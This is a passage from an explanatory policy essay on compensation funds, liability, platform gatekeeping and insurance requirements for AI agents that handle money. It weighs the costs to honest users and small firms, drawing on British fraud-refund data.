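However, a fund doesn't deter anyone. The man behind Jun still has an expected cost of $1,000, and he pays no levy if he leaves his agent unregistered. Charging identity providers more when their customers cause more claims would restore some of the incentive.

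The fund would also have to decide what counts as proof. A car collision usually leaves physical evidence, but a victim whose account was emptied may be unable to show whether an agent or a human thief did it.

### What would it cost honest users?

Honest users would pay for most of these measures through higher prices. Victims already bear much of that cost. In Britain, total refunds stayed about the same because higher refund rates offset the fall in fraud. The new cost was for prevention and administration.

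Small users have a stronger complaint. People in the payments industry told Frontier that the rule could keep new firms out and lead existing ones to drop risky customers. Frontier found no clear evidence that fewer firms were entering the market or that more were leaving, but its review covered only the rule's first year. One firm's refund costs also rose by an amount equal to 2.6 percent of its revenue. Agents that only read calendars could reasonably be exempt from bonds and insurance.

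Large platforms can absorb losses that would ruin a small competitor, so heavy legal duties may leave a few of them deciding which agents can trade. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed enforcement duties create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Amazon, for instance, could cite its liability as a reason to block a competitor's shopping agent. Letting a platform avoid liability by accepting any agent with adequate insurance would give it less excuse to turn competitors away.

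Insurers would have little past data for setting premiums. If one agent in 1,000 does $50,000 of damage in a year, a fair premium is $50, but if the rate is one in 100, it is $500. A faulty update to a popular model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, which rarely happens with cars.

Low limits on cover would keep early mistakes small, and compulsory reporting would let insurers gradually correct their prices. Britain's regulator had figures on about 438,300 claims after 18 months because it required firms to report them. An insurance requirement for agents could build up loss data in the same way, but the first customers would probably pay too much.
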